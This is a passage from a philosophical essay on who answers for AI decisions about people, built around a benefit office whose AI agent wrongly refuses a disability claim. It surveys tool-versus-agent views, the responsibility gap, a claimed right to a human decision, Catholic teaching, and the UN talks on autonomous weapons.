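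He then distinguishes activation from delegation. A human delegate normally accepts a task and takes on responsibility for it, along with the power to carry it out. A delegate who is forced to do the task doesn't take on that responsibility. A machine cannot refuse to start, so pressing the button only activates it. People respond to triggers too, but a person whose alarm clock goes off can stay in bed. Even if a programmer made the machine reject some instructions at random, Calderonio would attribute those refusals to the programmer's will.

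The point about acceptance is sound and matches the legal model of agency, in which both sides must consent. Nobody in the benefit office accepted the job of judging this applicant, so the manager cannot say that somebody else took it on. But it is much less clear that the machine therefore does nothing of its own. The start button explains how the process began, but not what settled the applicant's case, which is what she wants to know. Calderonio's treatment of refusals also makes his claim impossible to disprove, because he could attribute any refusal by a machine, however well reasoned, to its programmer.

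### Owned servants

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson's argument in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) doesn't depend on denying that machines act. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", not people you own. *Clones should not be slaves* (Bryson, 2015) explains that she stopped using the phrase in talks because nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history.

Bryson defines a robot as any artefact in the real world that turns perception into action. A digital assistant that talks with people counts as a robot, and she calls it an agent. But people design, make, own and operate robots. They also determine the robots' goals, if only by choosing how the robots will learn. When a tool does damage, the operator is ordinarily at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was defective, and she sees no reason to make an exception for clever tools. Blaming a robot would be like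 blaming the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib on a few "bad apples" among the privates, when the ultimate responsibility lay in the chain of command.

Her best example is an unstaffed railway station. It works well on most days and may sell tickets in more languages than a rural clerk could. But when a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find the stranded passenger a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved a salary, but it has lowered the standard of service it answers for from what a reasonable person could do to what a machine can do, and it decides how much to spend on the machine. The applicant with the refusal letter is in much the same position as the passenger.

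Bryson also argues that the people who build robots have duties. They should make machines to which owners owe nothing, with memories backed up elsewhere and bodies that are easy to replace, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a fire. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* describes this as an obligation not to build AI to which people would have obligations. Her position is partly a proposal about what to build, and it would not justify mistreating a machine that could suffer if someone built one against her advice.

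Ownership supports Bryson's conclusion about responsibility better than it supports the claim that people are the only agents. A farmer has to pay for the sheep his dog kills, but the dog still acted. Bryson can accept this because her conclusion requires only that the owner be liable. If the office owns or controls the agent, the office is responsible for the refusal, however much the agent chose along the way.

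### Johnson's landmine

The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, tries to show why computers cannot be moral agents. She takes five conditions from the standard philosophical account of action:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The mental states cause that behaviour.
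4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers plausibly meet every condition except having mental states that include an intending to act. She shows what the intending adds by imagining two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs about Mary and the same desire to stop her from doing something terrible. Both have a gun within reach, but only John shoots. John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and Johnson traces the difference to their freedom. A computer might be unpredictable and so "free" in some sense, but she says we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally.

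If nobody can tell whether a machine's freedom is of the right kind, that is a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents on their own. It doesn't support Johnson's stronger conclusion that they never can be, because the same uncertainty means nobody can rule out the right kind of freedom for every future machine. She also admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, which makes it an awkward standard for anything else.

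In the more useful half of her paper, Johnson rejects the idea that tools are morally neutral. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a battle and dies. The designer and the soldiers never meant to kill that child, but the mine did what they had prepared it to do. She calls such artefacts moral entities because people deliberately made them ready to behave in certain ways. The designer, the artefact and the user act together, and all three can be morally evaluated. She argues that this remains true of a program that learns better ways of breaking into computers until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. They are engaging in "risky behavior" by making and releasing such a program.

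On her account, the applicant at the benefit office can complain about the software itself, which someone set up to proceed without evidence, as well as about the manager and the supplier. Her account also fits the chatbot, which refused nobody but could still steer the caseworker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a similar idea, that technologies are "active mediators" of what people perceive and do.

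A recent argument avoids the problem of freedom. In *Asymmetric Communication*, the computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio (2026) holds that responsibility depends on a position within human practices, which no amount of capability can supply. A caseworker who signs a refusal vouches for it. Others can demand her reasons, and she faces consequences if they are bad. A language model can produce the same sentences without making that commitment, so Fenoglio concludes that responsibility cannot pass to it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that position. The argument explains well why the benefit agent cannot be accountable to the applicant. But nobody in this office vouched for the applicant's letter, and the argument doesn't imply that anyone did.

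### Skill and control

In *An Agent or a Tool?*, David Holtgrave (2025) grants that AI can be described as an agent, but asks whether that description explains anything when a person is also involved. If someone who doesn't know how to use a toaster burns their hair with it, the toaster's agency is a poor explanation. Holtgrave then imagines a painter who buys a robot-painter. Its pictures come out wrong at first, but with practice the painter learns what to ask for and what to expect, and the robot becomes another instrument, like a brush. A bystander without that practical knowledge still sees two artists at work. Holtgrave concludes that talk of the machine's agency reflects the speaker's ignorance of how to use it.

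Holtgrave answers two obvious objections. The first is that nobody can fully explain what happens inside many AI models, but a photographer can master a camera without knowing its physics. The second is that the same prompt can produce different results, but Dadaist artists used chance deliberately, and someone who throws dice can intend a random outcome.

The harder objection is that people are predictable as well. A manager who has worked with a caseworker for ten years may know exactly what she will do with a thin file, but that doesn't make the caseworker a tool. Holtgrave considers a labourer on a building site, who is part of the equipment in one sense and an agent in another. He replies that if the building fails, it would be implausible to blame the boss's lack of skill in using the labourer. That is true, but it assumes the difference between labourers and machines that the argument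 was meant to establish. The painter also sees every canvas, whereas the benefit manager never reads the letters and so has little chance to acquire the knowledge that would make the AI agent an instrument in Holtgrave's sense.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat control of AI as something people have to maintain. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how people should treat it. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

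Critics have attacked the prediction most. One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says it is "deeply wrong" to see AI as just a new tool that can be controlled without breakthroughs. Another, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all big decisions. AI would then be a tool in name only. The prescription could still hold if the prediction failed, since people can have good reason to try to keep control they are losing. But people don't always keep control where they "can and should", as when the benefit office gave up control it could have kept.

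### What dignity requires on this view

These writers think the threat to the applicant's dignity comes from people who use the machine to avoid answering to her. To treat her with dignity, some person or institution must take responsibility for the refusal, explain it and correct it if it was wrong. This also limits what the office may say. "The system has assessed your claim" describes a step in the process, but it is an excuse when the office offers it in place of a reason. Bryson would have people speak of machines operated correctly within the limits set for them, and never of machines taking ethical decisions.

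In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to things, in particular social settings, rather than a quantity inside a model. A company that persuades the public that its models are "agentic" may therefore be able to shift blame from itself onto an opaque neural network. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) compares AI with Talos, the bronze guardian of Greek myth, and the Golem of Jewish legend. It similarly concludes that the ethical risk comes from displaced human responsibility rather than the machine's autonomy.

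The warning about excuses is well founded, but Timaite and Castelle's theory fits poorly with the claim that people are the only agents. If agency is something people attribute, then calling AI a tool is also a social choice that can serve someone's interests. A supplier might call its product "just a tool" so that the office takes all the blame.

### The responsibility gap

Keeping responsibility with people is harder when no person foresaw what the system would do. Andreas Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if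 the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

Matthias argued that learning machines break this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the dog to gallop, and the parents could not have expected it to.

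Matthias traced the loss of control to how such machines work. A neural network stores what it learns as numerical weights, and nobody can read them to see what it has learned or missed. A system that learns by trial and error during use must make some errors. An agent may also act where its maker cannot see it. As a result, some harms occur that nobody had enough control over to be blamed for. Matthias thought that giving up the machines was unrealistic.

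The benefit agent fits this description only partly, because its model probably doesn't change during use. But the manager didn't know that the agent would proceed without the report, and its developers may never have considered whether it would.

The main reply is that the manager knew enough when switching the system on. Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, compare the user of an autonomous system with a driver who has epilepsy. The driver knows he could have a seizure but sets out anyway, loses control and injures a cyclist. Most people would hold him responsible even though he had no control when he crashed. He caused the injury, knew about the risk and was able to weigh it. Lauwaert and Oimann say the same of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon that kills civilians. Someone who didn't know about such risks may still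 be responsible if they had a duty to find out. Calderonio also bases the commander's responsibility on the decision to activate the weapon.

This answers much of Matthias's argument, at least for the benefit office. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without proper warnings, but he thought there might be no safer system to sell. He also rejected having an expert check each of a cancer-detecting machine's diagnoses, because people would use the machine where no expert was available. The benefit office has caseworkers who could have read the refusals, but it decided to save their time.

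Which cases the reply covers depends on what counts as foreseeable. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. They count a harm as foreseeable if its general kind is, even when nobody could predict the particular accident. But a kind can be described so broadly that it includes every error ("the agent will sometimes make mistakes") or so narrowly that it includes almost none ("the agent will discount letters from one rheumatology clinic because of their layout"). A missing hospital report is an easy case, since every benefit office knows that hospitals send records late. With a stranger error, the manager's blame would depend on how broadly one describes the risk, and the epilepsy example doesn't show how broad that description should be.

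Taking a known risk is not always wrong. Careful drivers know that driving sometimes kills people, but we don't usually blame them for accidents they couldn't avoid. If the office had tested the agent thoroughly and found that it made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, deploying it might have been reasonable, and then nobody may be to blame for its mistake about the applicant. Such cases existed before AI. Matthias mentions a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of their own, and notes that societies spread such costs through taxes and insurance. Even when no individual deserves punishment, the institution can still owe the applicant her benefit, an explanation and an apology.

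Lauwaert and Oimann add that blame is only one way to affirm a victim's dignity. Punishing a wrongdoer shows that the victim mattered, but so does holding a funeral for a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon. For the applicant, a prompt correction from someone who had read her file might do more to affirm her dignity than a reprimand for the manager.

Holding whoever deploys a system responsible can also mean blaming the wrong person. A junior official may use a system because the ministry has bought it and abolished the alternative. Matthias later emphasised power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. The argument from deployment is therefore strongest against those who had a real choice about whether and how to use the system.

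### Whether "mere tool" is now false

Alexander van Biezen (2025), in *AI is not a Tool*, argues that AI can no longer be seen as a "dumb tool", because organisations increasingly hand over decisions that only people used to make. He worries that this creates blind spots and wants policies that keep people overseeing the systems. His study is conceptual and has no data of its own, but his description is supported by evidence that coding agents make most of the decisions about how to carry out a plan. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further. They call some advanced systems "de facto centers of power" that shape information and coordinate behaviour, and argue that treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure has produced contradictory rules.

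Van Biezen's criticism is right about anyone who thinks the benefit agent is as passive as a spreadsheet. A manager who makes that mistake won't look for choices the agent has made about missing evidence. The criticism has little force against Bryson, who calls robots actors, or Johnson, who says that artefacts are far from neutral. Van Biezen also wants people to keep oversight, so he largely agrees with both of them about where responsibility should lie. Defenders of the tool view should drop the word "mere", since they can accept that the agent makes choices and still say that the office must answer for all of them.

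### Does humanlike AI make people seem less human?

Bryson had another reason for resisting humanlike descriptions of machines, which was that she thought they devalue real people. In 2010 this was mainly an argument, but Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill have since tested something close to it in five experiments published in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology*. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes their work. They hypothesized that people who see emotional abilities in a machine mentally group it with humans, and that this lowers their view of people because the machine still seems to have less of a mind than a person.

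| Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | A video of a humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour | Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it and gave more support to harsh treatment of workers, such as tracking devices and meal-replacement shakes |
| 451 | The same videos, with the robot's abilities described as moderate or superhuman, such as X-ray vision | With moderate abilities, the dancing robot led people to see others as less human; with superhuman ones, as more human |
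| 651 | A description of a therapy program that responds to emotions, a medical diagnosis program or a simple survey program | Only the therapy program increased dehumanization |
| 280 | An article presenting AI as emotionally capable or as emotionally limited | The "capable" group rated AI as more human and people as less so, and more often chose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one after reading about Amazon's working conditions |
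| 331 | A customer service assistant with emotional skills or purely functional ones | The "emotional" group rated a human operator as less human and was less likely to give a $0.25 bonus to a mental health fund for the company's human staff |

The experiments support Bryson in one respect, because they show that giving a machine the appearance of feelings can lower people's regard for other people and slightly change what they do with small sums of money. But Dolan reports the direction of the effects, not their size. The studies also measured responses shortly after people watched a video or read a text, so they do not show what happens to someone who works beside such a system for years. The reversal with the superhuman robot also means that more impressive machines need not make people seem less human.

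None of the experiments tested the effect of calling AI an "agent". The closest comparison is the medical diagnosis program, which had advanced cognitive abilities but no emotional ones and produced no more dehumanization than the survey program. A benefit office that wanted to avoid dehumanization would therefore have more reason to remove expressions of sympathy from the agent's letters than to stop calling it an agent.

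## The view that a machine's decision about a person fails to respect that person

Suppose the benefit office does everything defenders of the tool view ask. It accepts full responsibility for the agent's refusals, corrects mistakes promptly and never lets an official blame the system. Suppose too that this refusal was correct, and any experienced caseworker who read the file would have made it. Some philosophers think the office has still wronged the applicant, because it refused her without anyone thinking about her. The Catholic Church takes a similar view of the gravest decisions.

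Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person who faces a grave decision has a claim to a decision-maker who grasps what is at stake for them, can show mercy and can answer for the result.
2. A machine can do none of these things.
3. An institution that leaves a grave decision to a machine therefore denies the person something they have a claim to.
4. The claim is about who decides and how, so the institution wrongs the person even when the machine decides correctly.

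The argument depends at least as much on what people are entitled to as on what machines can do, although public debate is mostly about the latter. A parking meter can't show mercy, yet hardly anyone thinks it violates their dignity. Limiting the argument to grave decisions would exclude parking meters, but someone would then have to say which decisions are grave. A decision about disability benefits probably is, for a woman whose rent depends on them.

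The three things people are supposed to have a claim to are also quite different. A manager who stands behind every letter can answer for the result, whatever software wrote it. It is harder to judge whether a machine grasps the stakes. A current language model could write a more perceptive page about life with multiple sclerosis than a tired caseworker would, but whether that counts as grasping the stakes depends on the unsettled dispute about understanding. These writers usually mean that the stakes should matter to whoever decides.

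Mercy is the hardest to get from a machine, and also the hardest to claim as a right. Showing mercy means treating someone less harshly than the rules allow, out of concern for them. The office could program its agent to give everybody an extra month when a hospital report is missing, but that would only be a milder rule. And if the applicant were entitled to mercy, it would be hard to distinguish from justice. A caseworker who bends the rules only for applicants she likes is also being unfair to the rest. It is more defensible to claim that the applicant should have a decision-maker who can notice when a rule fits her case badly and refrain from applying it.

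### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka gives a detailed version of the argument in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). She focuses on decisions where someone already has duties to the particular person affected, as a judge does to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. She thinks weapons and driverless cars raise different problems because they often act too fast for anyone on the spot to take back control, whereas a judge usually has time to think.

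Susienka doubts that AI can ever be free of its makers' values, but she supposes for the sake of argument that it reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Even then, she argues, recognition respect would be missing, which is the respect that people can claim simply as persons. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, somebody has to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. That means endorsing the judgement about this person as one's own, while aware of what it will do to their life. An official who passes on an AI system's conclusion without doing this has only reported it.

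This problem differs from Matthias's responsibility gap. In Susienka's cases the decision may be right, and it is clear whose job it was to make it, because the judge or the doctor had that job before the machine was introduced. So accepting liability afterwards doesn't supply the respect that was missing.

She considers the reply that a court could treat everyone as moral equals by putting them all before the same unbiased AI judge. She answers that the court would treat everyone the same without recognising anyone, since no judge would have looked at the defendant and seen a vulnerable person of equal worth. She adds that people who make such decisions often feel burdened by them even when they decide rightly, and that we might have reason to worry about a judge who felt no such burden.

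Susienka accepts that many AI systems have the rudiments of agency, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. But she thinks the moral agency needed for such decisions takes more, including self-consciousness, emotion, and a body that can suffer the sort of misfortune the decision is about. She draws on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. A caseworker who had nursed a sick parent, for example, could truthfully tell the applicant, "I know what this means for you." Susienka also cites Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who argue that moral judgement needs abilities, such as moral imagination, that machines cannot have even in principle.

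"Even in principle" is a very strong claim, and Susienka's own is more modest. She says that the rise of AI agents gives no reason to presume that they will become capable of self-reflection. She may be right, but having no reason to expect something doesn't prove that it won't happen. Her other argument would hold even if such a machine appeared, because a machine that could bear the moral weight would still lack the obligations that people have to one another, and whether to give it the job would remain an open question. This makes her position less vulnerable to progress in AI, but it also relies more heavily on the idea of a relationship. A defendant at least stands in front of the judge, whereas the caseworker may never have met the applicant, and whatever the caseworker owes the applicant probably comes from her office or from their being fellow citizens.

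Susienka is less convincing on statistics. She says she deserves "a judgment about my case", and complains that AI systems judge people by their postcode or their parents' actions. Her main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It has wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. It was supposed to be one consideration among several, but she says courts have often relied on it alone. Its owner rejects many of these criticisms. Her complaint fits a program that turns a few facts into a score, but it fits the benefit agent less well, because the agent processes the whole file, including the doctor's letter about the stairs. She is also wrong that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". A doctor's prognosis for a particular patient depends heavily on what happened to other patients, and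 the caseworker would also judge the applicant partly by what she had learned from earlier files.

Her conclusion is more cautious than the four-step argument. She defends a right to a human decision in "at least some" high-stakes cases and wants public deliberation to settle which ones, though she expects them to involve liberty, health and close relationships. She also allows that AI might sometimes be the best option overall, and she would not stop people from choosing an AI judge. On her view, the office that uses an agent has given up something morally important and needs a good reason. Saving caseworkers' time might not be a good enough reason, but clearing a backlog that leaves sick people without money for a year might be.

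### Officials who treat people as numbers

One objection is that bureaucracies treated people this way long before AI. A caseworker with sixty files to close by Friday does not dwell on how each refusal will affect the applicant, whom she may know only by a reference number. If a human decision requires someone to bear its moral weight, many applicants have never received a human decision.

The sociologist Max Weber went further and treated impersonality as an achievement of bureaucracy. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he wrote that bureaucracy works better the more completely it removes love, hatred and other personal feelings from official business. This view has some merit, because impersonal rules protect applicants who would struggle to win an official's sympathy, as people who are angry, inarticulate or foreign often do.

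Susienka could answer that the hurried caseworker also fails the applicant, and that this doesn't excuse the agent's failure. That is fair, but it means the wrong isn't unique to machines. The office might do more for its applicants' dignity by halving each caseworker's load than by banning the agent. Susienka could also say that the caseworker, unlike the agent, is at least able to stop and pay attention to the applicant. The caseworker might do so after noticing something in the file, or because the applicant calls and starts to cry.

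That second answer leaves it unclear what the applicant can claim. If she has a claim to actual recognition, then many human decisions violate it too. If she has a claim only to the possibility of recognition, the office might meet it by letting her appeal any refusal to a person who has time to listen, and the agent could keep making the initial decision. Susienka clearly wants actual recognition, so she should object to careless officials as strongly as she objects to software.

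Biased officials are a bigger problem for the argument than busy ones. Imagine a caseworker who thinks that people whose illness comes and goes are mostly faking it. This caseworker understands the stakes, could show mercy and can answer for the result, but refuses the applicant out of contempt. In at least one respect this is worse than a decision by the agent, which doesn't despise her. Susienka admits that people who have experienced biased treatment may reasonably prefer a machine. But she fears that turning to AI for this reason means giving up on making people fairer, and on our responsibility to try. That may be a good reason for a society to keep training judges and caseworkers, but it does little to help the applicant, who needs a decision this month from the current officials.

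### Huq's alternative

The legal scholar Aziz Huq raises this kind of objection in "A Right to a Human Decision", a 2020 article in the *Virginia Law Review*, where he concludes that there is no good justification for such a right in general. He considers four possible grounds and finds each insufficient: that the right might make decisions more accurate across the population, serve people's interest in taking part and being given reasons, ensure that the state acts on proper reasons about the individual, or prevent harm to people other than the person the decision concerns. The title suggests a defence of the right, and Susienka mistakenly cites the article as one.

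Huq thinks the limits on machine decisions should depend on what predictive tools can technically do. Within those limits, he would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a program is well calibrated if its estimated chances match what happens. For example, about 80% of the applicants it gives an 80% chance of qualifying should turn out to qualify. Ideally, this would hold for people with fluctuating illnesses as well as for everyone else.

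Calibration in this narrow sense would do little for the applicant. If 60 in every 100 applicants qualify, a program that gave every one of them a 60% chance would be perfectly calibrated, yet its estimate would reflect nothing specific to her. Huq wants the right to address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination too. But it is still a right to a decision from a properly built and tested system, and it does not guarantee that anybody will think about her.

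If a conscientious caseworker who reads every file gets one decision in ten wrong, and an AI agent gets one in fifty wrong with nobody reading the files, an applicant who cared only about getting the right decision would choose the agent. Susienka could accept that choice and still say that the office using the agent withholds something from the applicant, just as a patient may choose the better surgeon and regret the surgeon's bad manners. But if having a person read the file matters so little when it competes with accuracy, it is hard to see it as a right that an office must respect in every case.

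Part of this view's appeal may come from how people receive bad news. Most of us would think it wrong for a hospital to tell a patient by automated message that she is dying, even if the message was accurate. Susienka says that someone who appreciates the stakes should both make the decision and communicate it. The hospital example supports her about communication, but it does little to show that a person has to make the diagnosis. A doctor could explain the software's findings to the patient in person and stay with her afterward. The benefit office could likewise have a caseworker phone the applicant to explain the agent's refusal, but unless the caseworker had the power to change it, the call might seem more insulting than a letter.

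### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Catholic version starts from the teaching that human dignity comes from God and not from ability. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on AI and human intelligence, adds that only a human being is "truly a moral agent", someone who decides freely, accepts the consequences and can follow a conscience. The two claims are compatible, even though moral agency depends on abilities and dignity does not. An unconscious woman has full dignity although she can't decide a benefit claim, and a machine would not gain dignity by deciding claims flawlessly.

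The note argues that a machine cannot take a person's place. Human intelligence grows through a body and a personal history, and data cannot replace what people learn from an illness or a reconciliation. AI can only simulate empathy, which requires recognising someone's "irreducible uniqueness" and understanding even their silences. The note also quotes Pope Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using set criteria or statistical inference, while human beings can also decide "in their hearts". By this distinction, the agent at the benefit office would have chosen refusal without anyone deciding on it.

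Readers who don't share the note's theology can accept that present-day systems have no conscience. They have less reason to accept that no machine could ever have one, because the note's argument for that depends on a religious account of the human heart and its openness to truth and goodness.

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV took up the same themes with more authority in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. He writes that AI has no conscience and bears no responsibility, and warns that institutions may delegate sensitive decisions to it entirely. He calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" but denies that it is morally neutral. He says that some systems are not "merely a tool", because contempt for some lives is built into them.

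AI can be a tool without being merely one, because the first claim is about who is responsible for it and the second is about whether it is neutral. *Antiqua et nova* insists that AI is "a tool, not a person", and that people who use it to accomplish a task are ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated. Whether a tool is neutral depends on what its makers have put into it. Leo XIV credits technology with great improvements in human life and does not think it is in itself hostile to humanity, but he thinks that each advance has also produced tools that do harm when people fail to direct them towards the good.

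According to the earlier note, evaluating such a tool means looking at the ends people use it for, the means it employs, and the view of the human person embedded in it. Evaluating only the ends would treat the technology itself as neutral, like a knife that can cut bread or a throat. The embedded view matters most here, and Susienka gives an example of how a tool acquires one. The designers of a bank's credit program have to decide which errors are worse. If they want above all to avoid bad loans, the program will turn away many people who would have repaid, because its designers gave the bank's losses more weight than the applicants'. The supplier of the benefit agent likewise has to decide whether it is worse to pay people who could work or to refuse people who can't.

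Such a choice need not amount to contempt, but it might if the supplier set the agent to treat every gap in a disabled person's records as a sign of fraud, or to count the cost of keeping her alive only as a loss. An official who used that system with the best intentions would still be carrying out the supplier's contempt. This is close to Johnson's idea that a landmine is a moral entity because people prepared it to do what it does.

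The objection that a system has contempt built into it applies only to particular systems, however, and a better supplier could answer it by building a different one. Only the objection that AI has no conscience applies to every machine that decides about people. A critic who uses the encyclical against the benefit agent should therefore say which objection they mean, because redesigning the agent would answer only the first.

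Leo XIV also asks who holds the power that technology confers. He observes that private companies, often operating across borders, now drive its development and have more resources than many governments. An applicant for disability benefits can vote against the minister responsible for them, but not against a foreign supplier that decides how to weigh one kind of error against another.

### Death by algorithm

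The dignity argument has had the most influence when applied to killing. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. A person it kills cannot appeal, so none of the remedies available to the applicant would help. If the argument works anywhere, it should work here. But war is also a hard case for it, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemies they know nothing about.

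In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average. He thought that a human being should make each decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for the life lost. He later argued that an autonomous weapon reduces its targets to objects, which is the same idea as the German courts' object formula. In his view, the targets become data for the weapon's sensors, and nobody considers whether there is an alternative to killing them.

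Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, compared the decision to kill with a trial. In "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012), he argued that due process includes being able to question whether the rules fit the case and appeal to human understanding. He concluded that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to a machine. A soldier's target gets no hearing, so only someone on the side with the weapon can ask whether the death is necessary.

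While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He later wrote that he had come to shoot at "Fascists", but a man holding up his trousers is visibly a fellow creature. The laws of war allowed Orwell to fire, and a weapon that applied them perfectly would have fired. The story shows what mercy adds to following the rules correctly. But it is only one case, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might behave better than soldiers because fear and anger would not affect them.

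The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that dignity is the right basis for objecting to autonomous weapons. In "Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?" (2016), he argues that critics stretch the concept too far, since it makes no difference to the victim whether a person or a machine directed the weapon. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reached a related conclusion in "Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity" (2019). She accepts that such weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but points out that other weapons do too. The family of someone who burned to death in an air raid would find little comfort in knowing that a human had chosen the target.

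Defenders of this view can reply that their concern is how the attacker decides, whatever the victim feels. A bomber crew may never see the people they kill, but somebody has considered whether to strike that place at that time. When a weapon searches an area for hours and picks out people who match a description, nobody has considered whether to make each particular strike. The difference is real but not absolute. The commander who launched the weapon also chose an area and a time, though less precisely, and killing with an anti-personnel mine involves no more thought about the victim than killing with an autonomous drone. Most countries have banned such mines by treaty, chiefly because they go on maiming civilians long after the fighting stops.

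A human decision doesn't guarantee dignity. Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that allowed hijacked airliners to be shot down, finding that it violated human dignity even though a minister would have had to give the order. Heyns and Asaro identify something that an autonomous attack lacks, but they don't show that being killed by an algorithm is less dignified than being killed by a bomb. Sharkey advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. They can also argue, for instance, that the weapons may fail to comply with the laws of war or may make wars more likely.

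The Holy See, which represents the Church in diplomacy, already makes this argument about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that the encyclical says nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". Because this rules out automated processes as well as opaque ones, even a perfectly transparent machine would not satisfy the pope. According to Human Rights Watch, both Leo and Francis hold that surrendering such decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity. Archbishop Balestrero told UN experts that machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot be accountable for what they do (Vatican News, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024). Another Holy See representative warned that when weapons become the combatants, the burden of responsibility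 disappears and states may go to war more readily (Altieri, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*, 2026).

In November 2026 the Holy See put these arguments into a paper for the UN talks on such weapons. InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) describes the paper's central claim, that two rules of war need human virtues that no machine can exercise. Distinction requires attackers to separate fighters from civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. The claim is more plausible for proportionality, which requires weighing lives against an advantage, than for distinction, which is partly a matter of telling a rifle from a crutch. Machines may already be good at that kind of recognition, and tests could measure how good.

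The Holy See wants an immediate moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it also wants a specific prohibition on those that target human beings or are likely to kill people by accident. The ban on targeting people follows directly from the dignity argument and would allow a system that shoots down missiles. The ban on weapons likely to kill by accident is about safety, and one could support it without any view about dignity.

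### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. In 2026 they seemed closer to acting. During one week of expert talks in March, the number of states in favour of starting negotiations based on a draft text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. A United Nations transcript shows that the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September.

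Some of the most prominent appeals used moral language much like Heyns's. In August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reports both that warning and the pope's appeal in October for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. Because the pope included freedom, his demand extends well beyond weapons, to judges and prisons.

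The review conference in November did not produce a mandate for a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that activists also blamed the United States. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can stop an agreement without refuting the dignity argument. Activists told reporters covering the conference that armed drones able to strike targets independently are already used in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely.

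## The view that handing over decisions diminishes those who hand them over

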